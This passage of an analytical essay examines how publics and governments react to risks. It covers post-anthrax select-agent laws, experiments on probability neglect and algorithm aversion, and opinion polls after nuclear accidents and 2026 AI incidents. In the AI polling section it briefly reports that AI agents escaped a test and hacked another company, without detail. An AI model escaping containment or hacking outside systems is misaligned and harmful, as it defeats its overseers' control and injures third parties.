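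The anthrax letters exposed a gap in the registration rules. Laboratories had to register only if they had sent or received anthrax since April 1997, so the CDC's list was probably incomplete when the FBI asked which laboratories held it.

Congress closed the gap with the Patriot Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October 2001. The act set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred "restricted persons" from handling select agents. These included people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, people who had been committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. A second law, in June 2002, made laboratories register the agents they possessed and submit staff fingerprints for checks by the attorney general. By the end of 2012,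 more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had approval to work with select agents.

The main securitising actors were the administration and its allies in Congress, and the referent object was public health and safety, at least in the wording of the laws. The 2002 law also covered diseases of crops and livestock, which were largely an economic danger. The audience was Congress, which had to pass the laws and was easy to persuade. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, the Patriot Act's provision on biological agents "sailed through Congress" at the height of the scare.

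The rules would work badly without scientists' cooperation, so scientists were a second audience, and a harder one to win over. Schatz reported scientists' fears for their intellectual autonomy in *When the FBI Asks, Should Scientists Tell?* More than one prominent researcher announced they would give up select agent work rather than comply. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

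It is less clear that the measures were extraordinary. Reppy (2004) describes a real change of purpose. Before 2001, rules for biology laboratories mainly protected workers and the public from accidental releases, while the new laws also dealt with who could be trusted. Excluding scientists by nationality would have been hard to defend in calmer times. But Congress legislated in public, and the government has to review the list at least every two years. The security claim seems to have succeeded while the measures stayed mostly within ordinary law, a combination that Floyd said the theory does not handle well.

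Germany, by contrast, had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity law in response. It treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease and relied on safety laws dating back to 1900, which already required researchers to hold a licence for dangerous pathogens. This suggests that a government can control the same microbes without treating them as a security matter. But Germany had no deaths to respond to, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of how officials described the problem from the effect of the attack itself.

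### What the rules did to research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the laws' effect on research in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They compared the number of papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus per dollar of research funding before and after the laws. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not covered by the select agent rules.

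| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. Dividing by that increase to remove the general trend leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

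Even those figures probably overstate how much the rules reduced research output per dollar, because government funding rose sharply at the same time. The biodefence research budget of the National Institutes of Health rose from $25 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2002, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. New research groups need equipment and time before they publish, so a sixtyfold increase would lower papers per dollar even without new rules. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't correct for this, because the biodefence money was not meant for *Klebsiella* research. Morse is defending rules he helped to write, but he soundly objects that the study also didn't account for changes in the type of research, such as a shift towards costly animal experiments in high-security laboratories.

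Several harms that critics predicted did not appear. The total number of papers rose, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reported that American scientists had not left en masse and that research had not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. International collaboration declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. Newcomers entered the field, though many soon left. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

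Publication counts don't measure how many attacks the laws prevented. Thefts are another possible measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents, and none involved a theft. That could be because the rules deterred thieves or because nobody wanted to steal the agents.

The absence of another attack is also weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that without the rules such attacks would happen independently, once every twenty years on average. The chance of a decade without one would then be about 61%, or 78% if the rules halved the rate. Someone who began with even odds that the rules had halved the rate should be only 56% confident of it after ten quiet years.

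The design of the rules is better evidence than either count. Anyone with some training can isolate many select agents from nature, so locking up laboratory samples offers limited protection against them. Laboratory control is far more valuable for the smallpox virus, which no longer circulates. Investigators concluded that the 2001 spores had come from a federal laboratory, and a ban on convicted criminals and certain foreigners does little to stop an insider with a clean record. An executive order in 2010 led officials to identify thirteen especially dangerous agents, and new rules required continuing checks on the people who worked with them.

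### Whether securitisation can be right

Wæver generally prefers desecuritisation, the return of an issue to ordinary political and regulatory handling. He worries that the language of security puts the state at the centre and encourages responses that escape legal control. In international politics, those responses can also provoke more of the same. When one state arms for defence, its neighbours cannot tell that the purpose is defensive, so they arm in response and all of them become less safe.

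Some critics reply that certain dangers, including climate change, are so grave that only emergency politics will mobilise enough resources. Floyd's theory of just securitisation, modelled on just war theory, instead sets conditions under which extraordinary measures are morally permissible. According to her *Symposium introduction*, there must be an objective existential threat that is sufficiently probable. What it threatens must deserve protection, and the actor must sincerely intend to protect it. The measures should not do more harm than they prevent and should have a reasonable chance of success. Floyd also gives rules for conduct during the emergency and for ending it.

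It would be hard to show that the anthrax letters met the first condition, because five deaths did not endanger the survival of the United States. A smallpox attack might have been catastrophic, but officials would have had to show that one was likely enough. *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory* (Rataj, 2022) argues that the theory depends on identifying "real" existential threats without allowing for how complicated that is. The objection is serious, but anyone who calls an emergency unjustified faces the same difficulty. The alternative is to study only how people came to accept a threat, not whether they were right.

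Other critics think the theory misdescribes how issues become security matters. Stritzel (2007) found tensions in how the Copenhagen School combines the speech act, the actor, the audience and the helping conditions. In particular, the theory requires the audience's consent but explains little about who the audience is or how it is persuaded. In the anthrax case, Congress and the scientists responded differently, and the theory does not specify whose acceptance mattered.

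Focusing on dramatic speeches can also obscure slow institutional change. The scholars others call the Paris School emphasise routine work such as surveillance, databases and border checks. The select agent programme now runs on inspections and paperwork, without anyone having to repeat the original warning. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes how the Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved many public health preparedness duties into a new department with 180,000 staff from 22 federal organisations. Once an issue has its own department, desecuritising it means changing budgets and careers as well as language.

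The theory also assumes a recognisable "normal politics" that emergency measures interrupt. This fits parliamentary democracies better than states where the government can routinely act without public debate. Researchers have nevertheless applied the theory widely outside the West, as E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* notes. It is hard to tell, for example, whether China's freeze on robotaxi licences interrupted normal politics. Newspapers learned of the freeze from unnamed sources, but that alone does not make it extraordinary, because officials there often announce little.

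Most of this debate treats emergency politics as a way of defending an existing order. Holm and Dreyer, in *Transformative securitization*, argue that a crisis claim can also help to remake one. They look at who makes the claim, how open the process is to the public, and whether lasting changes to institutions or norms follow. They found that some Danish and Norwegian responses to COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change strengthened the executive and narrowed debate, while others, mainly on climate, began with citizens and aimed at reform. These illustrative cases come from two wealthy, stable democracies, so they show that the second kind of response is possible but not that it is common.

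### Securitisation without overreaction, and the reverse

Securitisation concerns how people come to accept a measure, whereas whether the measure is an overreaction depends on its costs and benefits. Either can occur without the other. The closure of European airspace in 2010, which Meyer counts as an overreaction, resulted from ordinary safety guidance and did not require anyone to claim that a nation's survival was at stake. Similarly, schools did not need emergency powers to throw out apples during the Alar scare.

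A government can securitise a danger and still respond sensibly. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman criticised the select agent rules but accepted that strict control is important for smallpox. The same controls are harder to justify for a bacterium that a determined person could collect from soil, so one programme can contain both a reasonable precaution and an overreaction.

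A security response can also underreact to some risks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted experiments*, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the programme's review of certain experiments "the one small bright spot" in otherwise almost unmonitored pathogen research. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies a newer gap in the rules for viruses, which cover synthetic genetic material only when it amounts to a whole genome and so leave out shorter dangerous sequences.

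Securitisation can make an overreaction harder to correct. Outsiders could challenge the select agent rules because the laws were public and scientists kept publishing, so Dias and colleagues could count their papers. When a government makes the research itself secret, as the United States did with early nuclear technology, evidence of the harm caused by secrecy may also be secret.

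## Experiments on how people judge accidents

Experimenters can change one thing at a time by randomly assigning people to slightly different versions of the same event. Any difference in the answers must then come from that change or from chance. In case histories such as Love Canal, the danger, the press coverage and the politics all changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the response came from fear. Most of the experiments use invented events or small sums of money, but they can test whether people react as the theories predict.

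### Paying to avoid a shock or a cancer

Researchers test for probability neglect by varying how likely an outcome is and seeing whether people's responses change. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked some people to imagine an experiment that carried a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one that carried a chance of losing $20. Each participant read that the chance was either 1% or 99%, and said what they would pay to get out of the experiment.

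Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) report those results in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* and add their own experiment. They asked 67 Harvard law students for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Some students read only that the disease was cancer, while others read that it was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs.

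| Outcome to avoid | Increase in probability | Payment at lower probability | Payment at higher probability | Increase in payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | 99 times | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | 99 times | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |
| Cancer, plain description | 10 times | $59 | $241 | 4.1 times |
| Cancer, vivid description | 10 times | $212 | $250 | 1.2 times |

The first two rows give medians and the last two give means. Students who read the plain description took some account of probability, paying about four times as much to remove the larger risk. Payments barely changed among those who read the vivid description. In an earlier version at the University of Chicago, the median payment rose from $25 for the smaller risk to $100 for the larger one with the plain description, and was $100 for both with the vivid one, but that sample was too small for firm conclusions.

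The vivid wording more than tripled the payment for the smaller risk but hardly changed the payment for the larger. Students may have inferred from it that this cancer was worse than they had assumed, but that should have raised both payments. The answer sheet is a bigger problem. Students chose from seven amounts, the highest of which was "$800 or more". A tenfold increase on $212 would be over $2,000, so students who read the vivid description could not have responded in proportion. The limit doesn't explain why payments hardly rose, since $250 is well below it, but it makes the ratio in the last row a poor measure of how strong the neglect was.

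The electric-shock figures also show people underreacting. People would pay a median of $19.86 to avoid a certain shock, so avoiding a 1% chance of one should have been worth about 20 cents. They offered $7, or 35 times as much. Avoiding a 99% chance should have been worth nearly $20, but they offered only $10. Someone who neglects probability therefore pays too much to avoid unlikely harms and too little to avoid likely ones, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein concede in a footnote.

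Those shocks were imaginary. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked 70 students what payment they would demand to accept a shock, on the understanding that anyone who asked for less than the experimenters were offering would go through with it. For a shock straight after class, the median demand was $50 whether the chance was 1% or 100%. In the published version, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) state that the price "did not vary" with the probability. That claim is too strong, because the mean demand was about twice as high for a 100% chance as for a 1% chance. With only 12 to 23 students in each group and a few extreme answers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

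Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a clearer mistake from 1993, when people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, including terrorism. They also cite a 1998 experiment by Sandman and colleagues on nuclear waste and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in basements. A large difference in risk affected people's answers about radon, but they responded the same way to a one in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a one in a million risk. Outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Resentment of an imposed risk could justify stronger reactions to nuclear waste, but not the same reaction to such different levels of risk.

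### Watching a machine make mistakes

When a machine fails, people also have to decide whether to keep relying on it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this decision, with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application forms to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

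In four of the experiments, the researchers varied whether participants first saw the model's predictions, a person's predictions, both, or neither. In the remaining experiment, everyone saw both. The predictions were always shown beside the true results. Participants then chose whether the model or a person, usually themselves, would make the predictions that determined their bonus.

The model predicted better than people in every experiment. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. This was true even of participants who had seen both the model's and the human predictions, although 83% of them had seen the model do better.

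The size of the effect varied between experiments. The published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between having seen both forecasters and betting on the human in the first experiment, but only 0.15 in the largest, which had 1,036 participants. The researchers ran the largest experiment, a repeat of the first airline experiment, partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the first experiment suggests.

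Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's average confidence in themselves was 2.70 without seeing their own errors and 2.47 after seeing them, a difference that could have been due to chance. Only one of four experiments showed a clear drop in confidence in a person after participants saw that person's errors.

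People who had seen the model outperform them overreacted, by the definition used here, when they rejected it, because they gave up money despite having evidence that the model was better. In the first experiment, the model's predictions would have earned them an average bonus of $1.78, against $1.38 for their own. Those who had watched only the model had more reason to reject it, because they had seen that a supposedly sophisticated model was often wrong but not that they would do worse. None of these errors hurt anyone, so it is a guess that people would react the same way to a crash.

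Part of the aversion may come from a lack of control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A summary on The Living Library lists a desire for agency among five causes of algorithm aversion, along with a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's. A working emergency button might therefore have made Baidu's stranded passengers more trusting as well as safer.

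People also misjudge which failures are informative. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a paper whose laboratory experiments found that people expect an AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard. When it fails at something easy for humans, they infer too much about its general ability. A robotaxi that stops dead in moving traffic has made a mistake few learner drivers would, but it may handle harder situations well. For the same reason, people are too impressed when an AI succeeds at something hard for humans, which can make them careless.

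### Who gets the blame for a crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car became the first automated car to kill a pedestrian. Its software did not brake, and the back-up driver braked too late. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control. They described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated the human and the machine (or its manufacturer) from 0 to 100 for blame and, in most of the studies, for causing the death.

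When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, by overriding a correct decision and steering into the pedestrian, people blamed whichever had made it. The mistake added about 60 points to the blame rating, with no reliable difference between humans and machines. But when both were at fault, because one drove towards the pedestrian and the other failed to intervene, people blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies (786 and 382 participants), 11 points among 375 people who read mock newspaper articles, and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans.

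People blamed the machine less when a human was also involved. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to swerve received an average rating of 75.6. The machine's rating fell to 59.5 when a human was supervising it, and to 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was the back-up.

Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may underreact to faulty automation in shared-control cars. If juries excuse manufacturers, they have less reason to improve their designs. Similarly, before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to occupants because people attributed crashes to driver error. They did not design cars to protect people in a crash until regulation made them. People may also blame drivers unfairly. IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* describes research at the Delft University of Technology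 in which people put most of the blame on the human driver even when the driver could not reasonably have prevented the crash.

Still, 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for a prediction about juries, and the national sample is a better guide to a jury than paid online volunteers. The result also has little bearing on Waymo or Apollo Go, whose passengers don't share the driving. If overreaction occurs at all, Awad and colleagues expect it when a car overrides a careful human driver and kills someone.

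### From one faulty algorithm to the rest

People can blame a machine less than a human and still trust it less afterwards, because they can expect it to fail again without thinking it deserves punishment. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites several studies in which people were more forgiving of harm by an algorithm than of the same harm by a person. Its own 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, tested how far people generalise from a failure.

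In the first three experiments, half the participants read a real news story about a government algorithm that had miscalculated people's benefits or wrongly accused them of fraud. The other half read a version in which a person had made the mistakes. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make similar mistakes elsewhere. The average rating was about half a point higher for the algorithm in each of three groups: 205 online participants, 300 people chosen to match the American population, and 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. In a later experiment, the gap did not depend on how well people scored on a test of AI knowledge.

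The researchers attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are all alike. In an experiment with 403 participants, some read that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. Without this note, the ratings were 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Every group in these experiments read about a failure, so the results can't show how much the news story itself changed expectations. Some of the gap could come from people who already expected algorithms to make more mistakes. But general distrust of algorithms would not disappear after a sentence about contractors, so it is unlikely to be the main explanation.

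Whether this generalising is a mistake depends on what the systems share. Suppose an algorithm in one state proves faulty, a second state has probability *s* of using the same design, and a different design would have a 20% chance of being faulty. The chance of a fault in the second state is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × 20%, which is 60% if *s* is one half. Two human clerks don't run on the same code, so for them *s* is close to zero and the chance stays near 20%. It is therefore reasonable to generalise more from the algorithm than from the clerk.

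Participants learned from the note about contractors that *s* was, in effect, zero, and they stopped treating the algorithm differently. This suggests they were reasoning sensibly from a guess about shared designs. Longoni and colleagues say government systems are unlikely to be similar, since agencies hire different suppliers or build their own. If so, the guess was too high. A high guess would be right for a hundred robotaxis running one company's software.

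Generalising can also harm the people who do it. Participants who had read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for benefits or consumer protection from another agency that used an algorithm. Their ratings were 0.5 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale than those of participants who had read about a person's failure. Adding a human supervisor removed the extra suspicion. In an experiment with 304 participants, people rated the chance of error at 5.39 for a second algorithm acting alone, 4.60 for a second person, and 4.30 for an algorithm that assisted a person who made the final decision. Together with the blame studies, this suggests that a company could soften the public reaction to its failures by adding a human supervisor, even one who did little to make the system safer.

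### From a questionnaire to a law

Because these researchers assigned participants at random, they can say that vivid wording, or seeing an algorithm make errors, caused the difference they measured. They can't say how long the difference lasted, because participants answered minutes after the failure. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention that Slovic warned them people cannot stay afraid for long. If so, some of these reactions would be brief, though a belief that all algorithms are alike might not fade in the same way.

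These experiments did not measure support for bans or new rules. Someone who refuses to ride in a robotaxi may still think others should be free to, and someone who mostly blames the driver may still want stricter standards for the car. Awad and colleagues also point out that real opinions form amid emotional details, opinion pieces and the views of community leaders, which their experiments left out.

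The political consequences of small average effects are especially hard to predict because people influence one another. On the street near the old dump, one neighbour's slightly lower threshold for speaking up decided whether one person or ten raised the alarm. A half-point change in private answers could likewise lead to a national campaign or to nothing, and an experimenter who questions each person alone cannot tell which.

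## What opinion surveys show before and after accidents

Unlike experimenters, pollsters can measure reactions to real accidents, sometimes over decades. If they keep asking the same question, they can show when opinion changed and how long the change lasted. They can't show what caused it, because an accident happens to everybody at once, often alongside changes in fuel prices, politics and the news. They also can't show whether the change was excessive.

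A large swing in a poll may also reflect only small changes in individual opinions. Pollsters count people as for or against, so if many supporters are nearly undecided, a slight increase in doubt can turn a majority into a minority.

### Three Mile Island

Cooper and Sussman (2011) reported in *Nuclear Power Loses Support in New Poll*, a New York Times article, that American support for building more nuclear plants "plummeted" from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Both figures come from polls by CBS News and The New York Times. The polls are too far apart in time to show how much of the drop the accident caused and how much had already happened before it.

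ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) helps fill the gap with another series, which covers 35 years of answers on whether to build more nuclear plants. The polling firm Harris conducted the first poll, then worked with ABC News on the 1979 and 1980 polls. The later figures come from ABC News without Harris.

| Date of poll | Favour (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|
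| July 1976 | 61 | 22 |
| 5 April 1979 (a week after Three Mile Island) | 52 | 42 |
| 15 April 1979 | 44 | 43 |
| May 1979 | 52 | 42 |
| November 1980 | 47 | 47 |
| April 1983 | 27 | 65 |
| January 1985 | 26 | 67 |
| 30 April 1986 (four days after Chernobyl) | 28 | 68 |
| 19 May 1986 | 19 | 78 |
| March 1990 | 22 | 76 |
| June 2001 | 42 | 52 |
| June 2005 | 34 | 64 |
| July 2008 | 44 | 53 |
| April 2011 (a month after Fukushima) | 33 | 64 |

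In July 1976, supporters of nuclear power led opponents by 39 points. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, which reviews more than forty polls, puts the lead at 26 points shortly before the accident and 1 point shortly after it. So about a third of the fall in the lead came before the accident.

The lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979. It disappeared again in the autumn, when the official inquiry published its report, and returned to 12 points in January 1980. It was then 27 points lower than in 1976, and about half of that fall came before the accident. These proportions may not hold for the CBS and New York Times question, but they make it unlikely that the accident caused the whole 23-point drop.

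Opposition to local nuclear plants followed a similar course. The polling firm Gallup found that the share of Americans against a plant in their area rose from 45% in June 1976 to 60% in April 1979. Most of that increase probably came before the Three Mile Island accident, although Gallup linked it to the accident. A Harris poll had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and the answers had hardly changed when CBS News and The New York Times repeated Harris's question just after the accident.

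Many people saw the accident as a sign of further risk. In three early national polls, between 50% and 75% rejected the idea that it was a freak occurrence. The share who wanted to cut back nuclear operations until the government introduced stricter rules rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after the accident, then fell to 55% by 1980.

Yet the share of Americans who considered nuclear plants safe did not fall. In Harris's polls, 64% called them "very safe" or "somewhat safe" in October 1978, and 67% did the week after the accident. The share who answered "very safe" fell by five points, which may have slightly reduced support for building more plants. In 2011, ABC News found that 84% of people who considered the plants very safe wanted more of them, against 33% of those who considered them somewhat safe. If the same gap existed in 1979, a five-point move from "very safe" to "somewhat safe" would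 have reduced support by two or three points.

Asking people whether an accident changed their minds can suggest a larger shift than comparing polls from before and after it. After Three Mile Island, 42% told the pollster Cambridge Reports that the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. By January 1980, however, opposition to new plants in the Harris series was only 7 points higher than before the accident. Some of the 42% may have changed their minds and then changed back. Others had probably opposed nuclear power all along and used the question to say so.

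### Chernobyl and the years before it

The largest fall in the table, 20 points between November 1980 and April 1983, did not follow a major reactor accident. Part of it may reflect a change in pollster and question wording. Harris had asked about building more plants "in the United States", while ABC News asked about building them "at this time", so someone who accepted nuclear power in principle could still say no. The table therefore can't show how much opinion moved in those years.

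The figures for Chernobyl are easier to interpret, since ABC News polled before and after the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Support was 26% in January 1985 and 28% four days after the explosion, when the Soviet Union had released little information. It dropped to 19% by 19 May and was only 22% nearly four years later, so this shift lasted much longer than the one after Three Mile Island.

ABC News found 65% of Americans opposed to new nuclear plants in 1983, three years before Chernobyl. HuffPost, drawing on the Roper Center's archive of opinion polls, states that a majority first opposed them after the accident, which may be true of one pollster's question. In CBS News polls, support fell from 46% in 1979 to 34% in 1986, which also makes Chernobyl look like the turning point if there are no figures from the years between.

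Many people who opposed building new plants still wanted to keep the existing ones open. In April 1986, another pollster asked opponents of new construction whether existing American plants should keep operating, and 47% said they should while 45% wanted them shut.

### Fukushima

After the meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, approval of building more nuclear plants fell again on the same CBS News question. Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues reported in *Poll* that 43% of Americans approved, down 14 points since 2008. ABC News found an 11-point fall over the same period.

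Both comparisons start from a high point in support for nuclear power. Cooper and Sussman report that support was at its highest for three decades in 2008, when petrol prices were rising sharply. In the ABC News series, support after Fukushima was almost the same as in June 2005, when no recent accident could explain that level.

Polls taken closer to the accident show a smaller change. Koch (2011), in *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*, reported a Pew Research Center finding that support for increased use of nuclear power fell from 47% in October 2010 to 39% in the week after the tsunami. She also mentioned a Gallup figure of 62% from March 2010, but Gallup and Pew asked different questions, so the difference between 62% and 39% cannot be read as a 23-point fall in support.

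Gallup's own series gives the best test of whether the change lasted. Each March, Gallup asks whether people favour nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Gallup (2015) found 57% in favour in 2011, in a poll that ended just before the accident, and 57% again a year later. If Fukushima reduced support on this question, the effect had gone within twelve months. Support had already fallen five points between 2010 and the 2011 poll, so somebody with only the 2010 and 2012 polls would probably have blamed Fukushima for the drop.

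Support fell to 51% in 2015 and to 44% soon afterwards. Gallup thinks the decline probably had more to do with cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary, than with fear of accidents. The polls alone can't confirm this, but anyone who attributes the decline to the accident would have to explain why the effect was absent after one year and appeared after four.

Fear was also more limited than the drop in support suggests. Within days of the tsunami, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they were more concerned about a nuclear disaster in the United States. But later that month, Gallup (2011) found that a clear majority still believed American plants were safe, and that views on adding more had not changed in ten years. In the CBS News poll, 17% were "very concerned" that radiation from Japan could harm people in the United States, compared with 13% in the western states,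 which are closest to Japan.

Americans were judging a distant accident, and people in other countries may have responded differently. Around the same time, Reuters reported that most French people wanted to keep nuclear power, while Bloomberg reported growing anti-nuclear sentiment in Sweden. The French result measures support at only one point, so it doesn't show whether the accident changed anyone's mind. People in Japan were living with the consequences and had far more reason to change their views, so the American polls don't show how much opinion shifted there.

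### Why the AI polls don't form a trend

Poll results on nuclear power depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2010, with no recent accident, polls put American support between 47% and 70%. Resources for the Future compared twelve questions from 1979 and 1980 that linked new plants with a statement about safety, and found that wording alone could shift opposition by 40 points. Opposition ranged from at least two-thirds of people, who approved of a temporary halt until safety questions had been answered, to about a quarter, who objected to licensing more plants if the government insisted on better standards.

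Polls about AI vary in the same way. In July 2023, before any major AI incident, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

By September 2026, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company, and leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of them considered AI development too fast.

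The first poll asked what people wanted to happen and the second asked what they thought of the current pace, so comparing them can't show that the incidents reassured people. AP-NORC also offered a middle answer, "about right", which 27% chose according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Some of them might still prefer slowing down to speeding up if offered only those two options. YouGov is an established pollster, but the sponsor also matters, because an organisation that wants caution has a reason to ask questions that encourage cautious answers.

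Polls with more similar questions don't show a jump either. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on February interviews, and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026). All three polls came before the summer's incidents, and AP-NORC's 64% is within their range. This is only weak evidence that the incidents changed little, because differences in wording could hide a real rise of several points. Pew, for example, recorded 16% as "not sure".

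The answer options in a survey can change its results more than an incident does. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, 11% said a positive one, and the other half were unsure or gave no answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, almost everyone chose a side, with 57% answering "bad" and 42% "good", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The negative share was 18 points higher than a few weeks earlier and the favourable share was nearly four times as large, but it would be misleading to read these increases as signs of panic or of growing approval.

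Questions about what to do have similar problems. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development when the alternative was rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In its poll a month later, about six in ten said AI was moving too quickly.

The September polls found broad support for moderate restraint. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop development completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many expected AI to lead to medical discoveries. After Three Mile Island, most people similarly opposed closing the reactors but wanted tighter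 control.

The preference for restraint extends beyond the United States. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September. In every country, between 45% and 51% supported a pause on more powerful AI systems, and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue. These figures can be compared across countries because respondents were given the same choice on the same days, but they can't show whether support for a pause had grown.

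### Questions that pollsters repeated

Only a repeated question can show whether opinion changed in 2026, and few were asked both before and after the summer. Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's effect on society since March. The share of respondents who called the effect negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure in July, so it is a poor baseline for measuring that incident's effect.

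Longer-running surveys show that concern was growing well before the incidents. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in late June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years.

Much of the concern is about jobs. Pew found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected job losses within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. As in Wuhan, the worry that pollsters record after an incident may have more to do with jobs than with the incident.

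YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of more than 20,000 adults were very or somewhat concerned, and by November the figure was 43%. This question seems less sensitive to wording than most. When YouGov reworded it to avoid assuming that extinction was possible, and dropped preceding questions that might have primed people to worry, the result was again 46%. Later YouGov polling found that concern had increased since March 2025, again before the 2026 incidents.

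By September 2026 the average hid a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same incidents, so the incidents can't be the whole explanation. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and people may be taking their views partly from politicians they trust or distrust. Or the incidents may have alarmed liberals while Trump's dismissals kept conservatives calm. A poll repeated just before and just after July would help separate these explanations but couldn't prove either.

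The gap between the parties also seems to have widened within 2026. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too fast. The questions differ, but comparing the gaps is somewhat safer than comparing the totals, because wording that raises or lowers everyone's answers would leave the gap about the same. Particular words may still affect one party more.

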